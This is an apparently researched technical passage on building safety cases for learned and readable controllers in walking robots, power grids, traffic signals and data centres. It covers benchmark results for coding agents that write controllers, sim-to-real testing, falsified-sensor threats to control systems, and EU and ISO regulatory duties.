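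A learned tree would address Japan's concerns only for the part of the car that it controls. Suppose the four-rule car hits a vehicle from behind, and its recorder shows that the tree's inputs shortly before the crash were a gap of 41 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s. An investigator can see immediately that the car accelerated because the reported gap was over 40 m. If the true gap was 25 m, the cause lies in the perception network, and the investigator needs the camera images to find out why the network's estimate was 16 m too high.

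## Balance, contact and hardware in robots

When the four-rule car's controller fails, the fallback can brake the car to a standstill. A walking robot has no equally simple fallback, because it stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. Cutting power to a humanoid or similar machine makes it collapse, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *International robotic safety conference 2025* (2026). An emergency stop that cuts the power could therefore drop the robot onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

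### Why a walking robot cannot simply stop

In the simplest model of a walking robot, all its weight sits at a height *h* on a stiff leg that pivots at the foot. If the weight is a distance *x* ahead of the pivot, gravity accelerates it further forward at ω²*x*, where ω = √(*g*/*h*) and *g* is 9.81 m/s². For a weight 0.9 m above the ground, ω is about 3.3 per second. If the motors do not correct a 5 cm lean, it grows to 10 cm after 0.4 s and 20 cm after 0.6 s.

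Holding the joints stiff is better than cutting the power, but it works only at low speed. A robot moving forward at speed *v* tips over unless the point it pivots on is at least *v*/ω ahead of its center of mass. Engineers call the spot at that distance the capture point. At 1 m/s it is 30 cm ahead. If the robot's toes are only 15 cm ahead of its center of mass, it can safely freeze at speeds up to 0.5 m/s, but at higher speeds it has to take another step.

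The fallback for a fast-walking robot therefore has to be a walking controller too, and it needs working motors and sensors. That removes much of the benefit of the Simplex architecture, which relies on a fallback simple enough to verify. An engineer could instead cap the speed at 0.5 m/s, or keep people at a distance. A robot 1.7 m tall can hit anyone within about 1.7 m when it falls, so the monitor has to trigger the stop while people are further away than that.

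### Joints and contact

The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, has 29 motor-driven joints. Each joint has an angle and a speed, which makes 58 variables, not counting the position and tilt of the body. Pole balancing has only four variables, yet most of VESPA's attempts to prove a tree safe for that task ran out of memory. Dividing each variable into ten ranges gives 10,000 cells for the pole and 10⁵⁸ for the humanoid's joints.

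A robot's motion changes suddenly when a foot lands, because the floor starts pushing on it. If a verification program's box of possible states includes foot heights from 0 to 1 cm, the program has to follow two cases, one with the foot on the ground and one with it in the air. With two hands and two feet that may each be touching something, there are 16 cases.

Contact can also be over before the controller makes its next decision. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg moves at 0.25 m/s and hits a hand that gives way like a spring, pushing back with 75 N for every millimetre. For mass *m*, speed *v* and stiffness *k*, the largest force is

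F = v × √(m × k) = 0.25 × √(4 × 75,000) ≈ 137 N.

The arm reaches this force after 11 milliseconds. A program that makes 50 decisions a second has 20 milliseconds between them, so it may not react until after the force has peaked. At 1 m/s the force would be about 550 N. The useful requirement is therefore a speed limit near people, which a tree or a formula can provably obey, rather than a rule to back off after contact.

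### ControlHarbor

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues tested whether language models can write controllers for machines like these. In their benchmark, ControlHarbor, a coding agent (a language model that operates a computer terminal) has one hour to write a controller as a single Python file. The rules forbid neural networks and gradient-based learning so that an engineer can read the controller. The agent can try its controller on five visible simulated runs. The grader then tests it on 40 new runs, and at least 90% of them must succeed.

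The benchmark has 44 tasks on 13 simulated machines, ranging from a pendulum to a row of 20 vehicles and a humanoid. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 attempted every task, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted half of them. Of the 330 sessions, 215 passed. On the simpler machines the agents used textbook methods and almost always succeeded.

The legged machines were much harder. For these, Wei and colleagues used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning as a reference. A "parity" task required covering a set distance and earning at least 90% of the network's total reward.

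| Task | Requirement | Sessions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, parity | 18 m and 90% of the network's return | 1 of 9 |
| Two-legged walker, parity | 20 m and 90% of the network's return | 3 of 9 |
| Humanoid, parity | 15 m and 90% of the network's return | 3 of 9 |
| Humanoid, robust | 3 m under four physical changes | 6 of 9 |
| Humanoid, robust with parity | 8 m and 90% of the network's return, under five changes | 2 of 9 |
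| Humanoid, strong pushes | 3 m under pushes of 100 N | 0 of 9 |

Agents matched the reference on every parity task, but only in a minority of sessions. The best humanoid controller scored 6,315, compared with 5,579 for the network, and covered 15 m, a distance the network never reached.

Wei and colleagues then changed the physics and ran the successful controllers again, 16 times for each change. All three humanoid controllers failed every time under a push of 75 N and every time with motors 20% weaker. The reference network had not trained for weak motors either, but it kept walking in 62.5% of its runs with them. A hot motor or a low battery can weaken a real robot in the same way, so a safety case has to cover this ordinary fault.

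The parity task did not mention weak motors or pushes, so the agents had no reason to prepare for them. When the task required robustness, two of nine sessions produced controllers that matched the network's return and handled each change, including the weaker motors, in at least 15 of 16 runs. That task required 8 m instead of 15 m, so a slower pace may explain part of the improvement. With so few sessions, the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%.

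Even so, the results suggest that a controller produced by a learning algorithm or a coding agent will meet a requirement missing from its specification only by luck. The hazard analysis therefore has to come before the search, and the search has to test candidate controllers against every identified fault that the controller must survive.

Both robust controllers used SIMBICON, a walking method published in 2007. It switches between a few target poses as each foot lands, and it corrects the swinging leg with a short formula:

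hip angle = planned angle + c₁ × d + c₂ × v

Here *d* is how far the body is ahead of the standing foot, *v* is the body's speed, and the two constants set the strength of the correction. A faster robot puts its foot further forward, as the capture point requires. An engineer can see from the formula why a push changes the next step.

However, the best program survived strong pushes of 100 N in only 67.5% of runs, while a network trained with pushes, changed physics, sensor noise and delay survived them in 95%. The network is the better candidate today for an engineer who needs that ability, although neither approach passed the task that combined these pushes with the other disturbances. The one-hour limit may explain some of the failures. On one fast-walking task, agents that started from scratch passed in 2 of 10 sessions, while those that started from a controller for an easier task passed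 in 7 of 9.

Many agents also ended their hour with misleading test results. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the last check on the five visible runs had met the 90% mark. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a 45% failure rate, as the earlier calculation showed.

A pass in ControlHarbor is weak evidence of safety. A controller that fails four of 40 runs still passes, but its true failure rate could be as high as 21%. Wei and colleagues say that they offer tests, not proofs, and that they ran nothing on hardware. Textbook proofs exist for the methods the agents used on simple machines, but only for idealised models. No such proof exists for SIMBICON on a humanoid.

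### The gap between simulation and hardware

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) write in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* that controllers trained purely in simulation are often unsafe or unreliable on real machines. The delivery robot with the Simplex system, for example, strayed much further from its path in reality than in simulation. An assessor can't remove this gap between simulation and reality, but can ask the engineers to bound it in three ways.

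Engineers test or formally verify the controller over a range of values for friction, mass and motor strength, rather than a single value for each. The ranges should come from measurements, for example of hot and cold motors when the battery is nearly empty. They also have to test combinations, because a robot with a low battery may be walking on a wet floor. Training with values drawn at random from a range helps but does not guarantee robustness. In ControlHarbor, a network trained this way passed the robust task on the walker but failed every robust task on the hopper.

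Staged trials add one source of difference at a time, so that a drop in performance has few possible causes. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) describes such trials for a heavy rock-breaking machine. Before using the real hammer, the researchers repeated 500 simulated episodes in a second simulator, through the software that would run the machine. The controllers trained by reinforcement learning reached their targets noticeably less often than before when the task demanded high precision, while a controller that planned each movement did not get worse. The second simulator used the same learned model of the hammer's movement, so the drop probably came from the software, for instance from delays, rather than from the physics. The researchers had switched off all safety measures to test the controllers alone. That is reasonable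 for an experiment behind a fence, but the safety case needs another trial with the measures switched on.

Engineers measure the model's error by recording the real robot's movements and comparing each one with the model's prediction. They add a margin to the largest difference, and the proof or simulation has to include a disturbance of that size. A 1 cm error in the gap between two cars stays at 1 cm if both hold their speed. For the walking robot above, a 1 cm error in the position of its weight grows to 2.7 cm in half a second and to 14 cm in a second if the controller does not correct it. A legged robot therefore needs a more accurate model, or more frequent corrections, than its small one-step errors suggest.

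Simulation may be more reliable for choosing between controllers than for predicting failure rates. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested four learned controllers and a language-model agent on a small robot arm, with 45 episodes each in simulation and in reality. The ranking was the same in both. The agent succeeded in 29 real episodes and one of the learned controllers in 24, which gives 95% intervals of 50 to 77% and 39 to 67% for their success rates. The agent's lead was statistically significant in simulation but not on the real arm. Most of these systems were neural, but small samples are a problem for testing any controller.

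### Learned programs on real robots

Some learned symbolic controllers have been tested on physical robots. *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026) used a coding agent to improve control programs on ten simulated training cases per task, without human demonstrations. The researchers then ran the programs on a physical G1 robot to close a drawer, close a refrigerator door, or walk to a refrigerator or cabinet and stop. The programs largely worked on new objects, despite differences in shape and position.

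The program sets where the robot should walk and where its hands should go 50 times a second. A separate motion controller called SONIC carries out these commands, and a separate AI model finds the target in the camera images. A proof about the program could show that it never commands the robot to enter a forbidden area, but not that the robot will stay upright.

*MEMENTO* (2026) similarly transferred a program to a Franka arm, a common research robot fixed to a table. An evolutionary search had produced the program, which solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with cubes. The researchers kept its logic unchanged and replaced the simulator's inputs and outputs with real cameras and motor commands. They also made the program check each grasp and placement and repeat the move if a check fails.

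That check matters because a program that only counts its moves would continue as if it still held a cube it had dropped. Slipping grasps are a common problem. Wei and colleagues cite a system in which language models control robots through ready-made motion tools. Most of its remaining failures were slipped grasps, which happened below the level of the code the model writes.

In both projects, the readable part handled the task, while other software handled balance, grasping or vision. This division is sensible, but it limits what the readable part contributes to the safety case. The experiments measured whether the robots completed their tasks, so they are evidence that learned programs can transfer to hardware, but not that people can safely stand next to the robots.

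### Standards for factory robots

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the workplace it goes into. New editions of both came out in February 2025.

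IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 now lists almost every safety function with a default performance level (PL), a grade for how reliable the function has to be. The default for an emergency stop is PL c. The default is PL d for a protective stop, which a sensor such as a light curtain triggers, and for the function that limits the robot to a "reduced speed" of at most 250 mm/s, the speed of the arm in the contact example. The designer can choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. The standard also limits force and pressure for robots that may touch people, and it treats a trapped hand separately from a person's arm that can move away.

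PL d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this through testing alone would take three million failure-free hours, or more than 340 years, by the 3/*n* rule. Engineers normally reach such levels by analysing simple, well-understood parts. Putting the speed limit in a small separate monitor is therefore much easier than arguing that a learned controller meets PL d, even if people can read the controller.

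The new edition also requires a safe "normal stop", for example one that does not release the load at the end of a shift. This addresses the risk of an arm dropping its load, but not the risk of a robot falling over. A proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance. Such robots were already working in some facilities at the time.

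ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill this gap for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", whether on legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, so there is no finished text to certify robots against yet. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version in preparation. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It excludes homes and robots under an operator's continuous control. A later second part is to cover how companies integrate the robots into a workplace.

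China may move faster. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report for the news agency Xinhua that on 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including standards for electrical and mechanical safety. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to draft these standards, so there are no technical requirements to meet yet.

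### The EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, robots fall under machinery law. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. The two parts of ISO 10218 were officially recognised on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive. A manufacturer who follows them can presume that the robot meets the directive's corresponding requirements. For robots sold from 20 January 2027, the manufacturer has to check whether the standards have been listed again under the Regulation.

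Two of the Regulation's requirements can conflict in a walking robot. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command, and no moving part or held object may fall. A humanoid that stops immediately in mid-stride may fall, breaking the second requirement. Where the state of the art makes an objective unreachable, the Regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer could argue on this basis for a stop that includes one more step and a controlled crouch, but would have to show that the delay does not create a greater danger.

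The Regulation also has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy:

- the machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space;
- it must be possible to correct the machine at all times;
- software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep it for a year.

If such behaviour uses machine learning and ensures a safety function, an independent body has to assess it, even if the manufacturer has made its own declaration.

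It is unclear whether this covers a decision tree that stops changing after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that most machine learning systems have fixed parameters once in use, but it interprets the Regulation's scope as depending on a system's capabilities as well as on when it learns. On that reading, a frozen tree may still need an independent assessment. A manufacturer can reduce the uncertainty by giving the safety function to a hand-written monitor and using the learned tree only for the task. This separation is harder for a walking robot's balance controller, because losing balance is itself dangerous.

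An amendment to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, and most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Until standards on AI exist under the Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. The rules on self-evolving behaviour still apply from January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

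The amendment also clarifies what the AI Act means by a safety component. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned gait used only to save energy is therefore not excluded if a fault in it can make a humanoid fall on someone.

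*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) objects that the change leaves workers in limbo until 2028. It describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find the cause. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this objection, because its duty to record safety decisions starts in January 2027. But that duty covers only self-evolving systems, the data serves only to prove conformity when an authority asks for it, and the Regulation gives the driver no right to see it.

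## Cascading failures and attacks in critical infrastructure

A falling robot can injure people nearby, but a wrong switching command in a power grid can black out places hundreds of kilometres away, because each failed line adds load to the others. Failures also spread between kinds of infrastructure. In the San Francisco power cut, dark traffic signals held up robotaxis, which then got in the way of fire crews.

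Homes and hospitals need electricity and water even when a controller fails, so operators can't shut everything down and need a fallback that keeps the system running. Training data also contains few of the events that matter most. If a storm brings down two major power lines once every ten years on average, two years of recordings have only an 18% chance of including such a storm. Attackers may falsify measurements, causing a controller to issue commands suited to conditions that don't exist. Control room operators are responsible for the outcome, so they need enough time and information to reject a command.

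### The N-1 rule

Grid operators prepare for failures with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line or a generator, without overloading the rest.

Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, supply a city that uses 210 MW. Each line carries 70 MW, or 70% of its limit, so a controller that checks only line loading detects no problem. If lightning takes out one line, the other two have to carry 105 MW each. When the overload lasts too long, protective equipment disconnects one of them to prevent damage. The last line then has to carry 210 MW and disconnects as well, which blacks out the city.

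These lines meet the N-1 rule only while the city uses 200 MW or less, which loads each line to 67% of its limit. The figure would be 50% with two lines and 75% with four. The safe load on a line therefore depends on what else is in service, so a rule with one fixed threshold, such as "act above 90%", cannot enforce N-1. Operators check N-1 by simulating the loss of each component in turn, which takes 26 simulations per grid state for a grid with 20 lines and 6 generators.

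### A decision tree for a power grid

Operators can often relieve an overloaded line without cutting power to any consumers. Lines, generators and consumers connect to a substation through heavy conductors called busbars, and moving a line from one busbar to another changes the routes the current can take. Choosing among the many possible moves is difficult.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural network that chooses switching actions for a power grid into a decision tree. They trained the network by trial and error on a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 219 possible actions. They then collected states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, recorded three of the network's choices in each, and fitted a tree with 100 leaves to these examples.

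They then tested both on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks, with a decision every five minutes. An episode ended early if the grid collapsed.

| Controller | Completed one week | Completed two weeks | Completed three weeks | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 26 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 days |
| Neural network | 72 | 53 | 37 | 13.5 days |
| Decision tree, 199 nodes | 85 | 72 | 59 | 16.4 days |
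| 100 larger trees voting together, 190,628 nodes | 85 | 72 | 59 | 16.4 days |

In this test, the readable tree performed as well as a model almost a thousand times its size. The first row also shows that doing nothing is not a usable fallback for this grid.

The tree outperformed its teacher by too much for chance to explain, but the teacher was weak. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the teacher's training had not fully converged and that it still chose partly at random between similar actions, while the tree always gives the same command in the same state. A fairer comparison would have the teacher network always take its highest-rated action.

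Even the tree falls far short of what a grid operator needs. Its grid collapsed 41 times in about 4.5 years of simulated operation, roughly once every 40 days. Counting completed episodes also misses dangerous moments. In one scenario the tree completed all three weeks but briefly loaded a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, but a cascade could have followed if another line had failed at that moment.

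The tree also relies on different inputs than its teacher network does. The network's most important input was the loading of one particular line. The tree's was which busbar a certain element was connected to, and 14 of its 20 most important inputs describe connections. Operators think about switching in the same terms, so the tree is easier for them to discuss. But relying on connections can be dangerous, because the same connections can occur with very different loads. In the three-line example, a tree that used only connections as inputs would give the same command at 150 MW, when the city is safe, and at 210 MW, when it is one failure from a blackout.

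One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the examples and always gives the same command for one substation. The tree's first choice matched the network's in 78.3% of test states, but that agreement comes mostly from this leaf, so it is weak evidence about unusual situations.

### What a grid operator would still need

Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate, not a safety-certified system. They suggest using it to advise human operators and say real use would require action filters, contingency checks and a conservative fallback. Several kinds of evidence are missing even for an advisory role.

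| Missing evidence | Why it matters | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The grid meets N-1 after each action | Training examples began at 85% loading, but three lines at 70% can already be unsafe | Simulate every single loss after each proposed action |
| Behaviour during difficult outages | Storms and attacks can remove several elements at once | Add chosen combinations of failures to the test episodes |
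| A limit on overloads | Completed episodes can include a line above 120% | Set a maximum size and duration, and report the worst case in every episode |
| Performance on a real grid | The test grid has only 14 substations | Repeat the training and tests on a model of the operator's own grid |
| Behaviour after the grid changes | The rules refer to particular elements, and a new line may change what they do | Repeat the tests before each change |
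| Operators' ability to spot bad advice | A person who accepts every suggestion is no safeguard | Run the tree alongside the control room and plant faulty suggestions |

The first gap is the easiest to close. A shield could simulate the 26 possible losses after the tree's proposed action and block the action if any of them would cause an overload. Because the tree proposes only one action, the shield needs 26 calculations instead of the 5,694 needed to check all 219 actions. But if the shield blocks the action, the operator has to find a better one within minutes.

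Testing for collapses would also be quick. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 years of simulated operation without a collapse would show with 95% confidence that collapses happen less than once every ten years on average. Those 30 years are about 520 three-week episodes, which would take under three hours to run at the speed of the published tests. The tree would have to improve a great deal to pass, and the result would apply only to the events that the simulator includes.

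### Falsified measurements

Engineers can account for ordinary sensor errors in a proof by assuming a limit on their size, as with the radar reading that was wrong by up to 1 m. An attacker who controls the readings can exceed that limit and choose the error and timing that do the most harm.

Suppose a learned rule controls the pump that fills a 10 m high water tank. It reads the level once a minute, starts the pump below 4 m and stops it at 8 m or above. The pump raises the level by at most 0.2 m a minute. The rule leaves the pump on only when the level is below 8 m, so the level can never exceed 8.2 m. With a sensor error of up to 0.5 m, the bound becomes 8.7 m, so the tank still cannot overflow.

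Now suppose an attacker freezes the reading at 5 m while the pump is running and the tank really contains 5 m of water. The pump stays on, and the tank overflows after 25 minutes. A float switch at 9 m that cuts the pump's power directly would prevent the overflow, because nobody can alter it over the network. But if the attacker freezes the reading at 9 m, the pump never starts and the town runs out of water. Stopping the pump is not safe here either, so the tank also needs an independent low-level alarm.

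Grid operators can check measurements against each other, since the power entering a substation has to equal the power leaving it. Suppose one line brings in 90 MW and two others carry away 50 and 40 MW. If an attacker changes the 50 to 30, the figures no longer add up and the false reading is easy to find. If the attacker also changes the 40 to 60, the figures balance again. This check catches broken meters but may miss an attacker who knows the grid well enough to change several readings together.

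An attack that falsified line loadings would probably mislead the teacher network more than the grid tree, while one that falsified switch positions would probably mislead the tree more. Dmitruka and Freivalds tested neither attack.

Readable rules also help attackers, because anyone who obtains the tree can look up which reading to change and by how much. Keeping the rules secret offers limited protection, since a search program can find weak points even in a neural network. Before an attack, defenders can check each threshold to see whether one false reading would produce a harmful command, and add an independent sensor where it would.

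### Traffic signals written by a language model

The effects of local decisions spread through a road network too. A long green light fills the next street with traffic, and a queue that reaches back to the previous junction blocks drivers going elsewhere.

*EvoSignal* (2026) used language models to write and improve programs that control traffic signals. Every 30 seconds, the program scores four signal phases, such as a green light for east-west traffic going straight ahead, and selects the one with the highest score. The scores depend on queues, approaching vehicles, the space on the roads beyond the junction and the time since each phase last ran. The search began with 11 programs based on established methods and made 200 attempts at improvement. A traffic simulator scored the programs and reported where queues built up. The finished program runs without a language model.

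The program can only choose among four phases, each of which gives green lights to movements that do not conflict. The simulator enforces the 30-second interval and a 5-second yellow light at every change. Even choosing phases at random would not send two conflicting streams through the junction, although a random controller more than doubled the average travel time in one scenario. The safety argument for collisions therefore depends on the fixed logic, and the learned program mostly affects delay. A real junction needs more fixed safeguards, including enough time for pedestrians to cross and an independent device that detects conflicting green lights.

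The learned part can still cause harm by leaving a side street on red indefinitely. A simple fixed rule would prevent this by giving the next turn to any phase that has been red for four intervals in a row. Only one phase runs at a time, so once all four have run, no two have been red for the same number of intervals. At most one phase therefore reaches the limit at each decision, and no phase stays red for much more than two minutes, whatever program a language model might write.

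The researchers tested the main program on road networks in Jinan (12 junctions) and Hangzhou (16 junctions). They compared it with 12 other controllers, including conventional methods, neural networks and language models that choose each phase directly.

| Scenario | Waiting time, best of the 12 | Waiting time, EvoSignal | Reduction | Travel time, best of the 12 | Travel time, EvoSignal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
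| Jinan 1 | 43.2 s | 34.3 s | 20.7% | 274.0 s | 277.7 s |
| Jinan 2 | 38.3 s | 31.7 s | 17.1% | 266.9 s | 268.5 s |
| Jinan 3 | 40.0 s | 33.3 s | 16.8% | 260.2 s | 262.2 s |
| Hangzhou 1 | 36.8 s | 29.6 s | 19.7% | 304.5 s | 315.4 s |
| Hangzhou 2 | 61.7 s | 31.3 s | 49.2% | 329.2 s | 327.8 s |

The search used only the first scenario, so the program transferred well to other traffic and another city. But drivers would not arrive much sooner, since the best of the other controllers had a slightly shorter travel time in four of the five scenarios. *EvoSignal* defines waiting time as how long currently stationary vehicles have been stopped, so the program probably replaces long stops with shorter, more frequent ones. A second program, from a search that gave more weight to travel time and queues, beat all 12 controllers on all three measures in the first scenario.

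Three programs from the main search performed worse in heavy traffic than programs from a competing search method. In a synthetic test with 24,000 vehicles an hour in Jinan, nearly four times the number in the first scenario, their waiting times averaged 197 seconds, with a standard deviation of 67 seconds, compared with an average of 116 seconds for the competing programs. A city that expects a stadium crowd or an evacuation should therefore include such traffic in the search and test the chosen program on it again.

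### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

Google has used a learned rule at full scale in Borg, the software that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres. AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs with language models, found the rule. It is a controller only in a loose sense, because it directs computing work rather than physical equipment, but the case shows what persuaded a large operator to use a learned rule.

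A machine that has run out of memory cannot use its remaining processors. The rule tries to avoid this by giving each machine a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

*c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose the job would take half of both on machine A, so A scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B it would take half of the free processor capacity but only an eighth of the free memory, so B scores −4.9. The job goes to A because on B it would leave a lot of memory with few processors to use it.

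According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025 and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Engineers first tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google, the only source for these figures, reports that measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulation.

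Google preferred the rule to one trained by deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and because people could read it. Google DeepMind lists the advantages of readable code as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". The design around the rule matters just as much for safety, because Borg first finds the machines that can run the job and the rule only ranks them. As with the traffic signals, the rule can waste capacity by choosing badly, but it cannot choose a forbidden option.

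AlphaEvolve's later work on power grids improved a neural network rather than producing a symbolic controller. The network looks for the cheapest way to run a grid within its physical limits. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the network's share of feasible solutions rose from 14% to over 88%. Grid software would still have to check every solution, since up to 12% break a limit.

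### Government and nuclear guidance

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) asks operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. It focuses on machine learning and language models, but says the advice may also apply to other logic-based automation.

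CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. It recommends setting thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control, and keeping staff practised in running the equipment by hand. It also recommends checking AI outputs against other sensors, and sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network.

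CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. This does not directly rule out a program like EvoSignal's, because the language model is used only before the program runs. The operator still has to test the code as carefully as any other control software.

Human oversight works only if warnings are credible, so CISA tells operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. Suppose a dangerous grid state occurs once in 10,000 five-minute steps, or about every 35 days. A warning system that catches every one but also raises a false alarm in 1% of normal steps would give operators about 100 false alarms for each real one, or about three a day, and they may start to dismiss the warnings. A readable rule lets operators see which reading caused an alarm, but someone still has to check it.

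Nuclear regulators put even more weight on simplicity. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper with the British and American regulators, recommends using the simplest technology that can do the job and having conventional systems keep an AI component's outputs within safe bounds. The regulators state that the paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

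They also write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is fair for a large network that keeps learning, but too pessimistic for a small tree that no longer changes, because engineers can bound the tree's failure rate with random tests. However, a reactor has very few serious events to check those tests against. A small tree is also closer to the circuits that reactor operators are used to. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission notes that operators can memorise the logic of existing circuits and notice when one malfunctions.

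In one of the paper's examples, an apparently harmless AI system analyses maintenance records for a nuclear plant's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often. Each shutdown can force the reactor to shut down too, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than their designers intended. A hazard analysis that covered only direct commands would have missed this hazard because the AI system never controlled the reactor.

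### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems used in infrastructure as high-risk. The areas covered are critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its provider intends it as a safety component and it meets further conditions, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, which summarises the European Commission's draft guidelines.

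The Act excludes systems that follow only rules defined by people. The controllers discussed here are readable, but they probably still count as AI because a learning algorithm or a language model produced their rules. Whether they are safety components depends on what happens when they fail. The grid tree probably qualifies in active use, because a bad command could cut power to a hospital. Google's scheduling rule probably does not, because a bad ranking mainly wastes capacity. The traffic program is a borderline case, because fixed logic prevents conflicting green lights but a long queue can still delay an ambulance.

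Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep records, and show that their systems are accurate, robust and secure. The people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it. For a grid, a stop button is useful only if another controller or a trained operator can take over at once.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment of July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that systems already on the market by then can benefit from a grace period, whose scope the amendment clarifies. A system loses this protection if its design changes significantly, so an operator who plans to retrain a controller should find out beforehand whether retraining would count as such a change.

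## Assembling, challenging and updating the safety case

By now the engineer has a controller, some proofs, test results and a monitor. To turn these into a safety case, the engineer has to write down how they combine to support one claim, in a form that other people can challenge.

### A worked case

The most common way to write such an argument is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines it. Goals state claims, strategies explain how smaller claims support a larger one, and solutions point to evidence. Other boxes record context and assumptions. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) describes building the argument by stating a claim, defining its terms, choosing a strategy and writing the sub-claims,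 then repeating these steps for each sub-claim until evidence can support it directly.

The four-rule tree cannot serve as the example, because it does not keep a safe following distance. Suppose the engineers train a new tree with a single input, the spare distance. This is the gap minus the safe following distance for the current speeds of both cars, from the earlier formula with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² during that time, braking of 6 m/s² for the car and up to 8 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. The new tree has three leaves:

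- spare distance under 2 m: brake hard, at 6 m/s²;
- 2 to 25 m: hold speed;
- over 25 m: accelerate at 2 m/s², up to a speed of 20 m/s.

When both cars travel at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 24 m, so the car brakes hard at gaps below 26 m. A compact safety case, with invented test figures, could look like this:

- Top claim: the car does not run into the vehicle ahead.
  - Operating domain: dry roads, speeds up to 20 m/s, and no vehicle cutting in closer than the safe distance.
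  - Requirement: a car that brakes at 6 m/s² within 0.5 s of losing the safe distance does not hit the vehicle ahead. Evidence: the derivation of the formula.
    - Assumption: the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s².
  - Proof: the tree commands hard braking whenever the true gap is below the safe distance, and never accelerates at more than 3 m/s². Evidence: the three leaves.
    - Assumption: the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s².
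  - State estimate: the estimated spare distance is never more than 2 m too high. Evidence: 3,000 comparisons with laser measurements on a track.
    - Assumption: errors on the road are no larger than on the track.
  - Code: the compiled program gives the same commands as the tree, and the brakes respond within 0.5 s. Evidence: runs on both sides of each threshold, and timing measurements.
    - Assumption: production cars use the same computer and compiler.
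  - Tests: the whole car fails in at most 0.1% of approaches. Evidence: 3,000 random approaches without a collision.
    - Assumption: the approaches resemble real traffic.
  - Monitor: if the tree or its radar fails, a separate monitor with its own sensor stops the car in time. Evidence: tests with injected faults.
    - Assumption: no single fault disables both.
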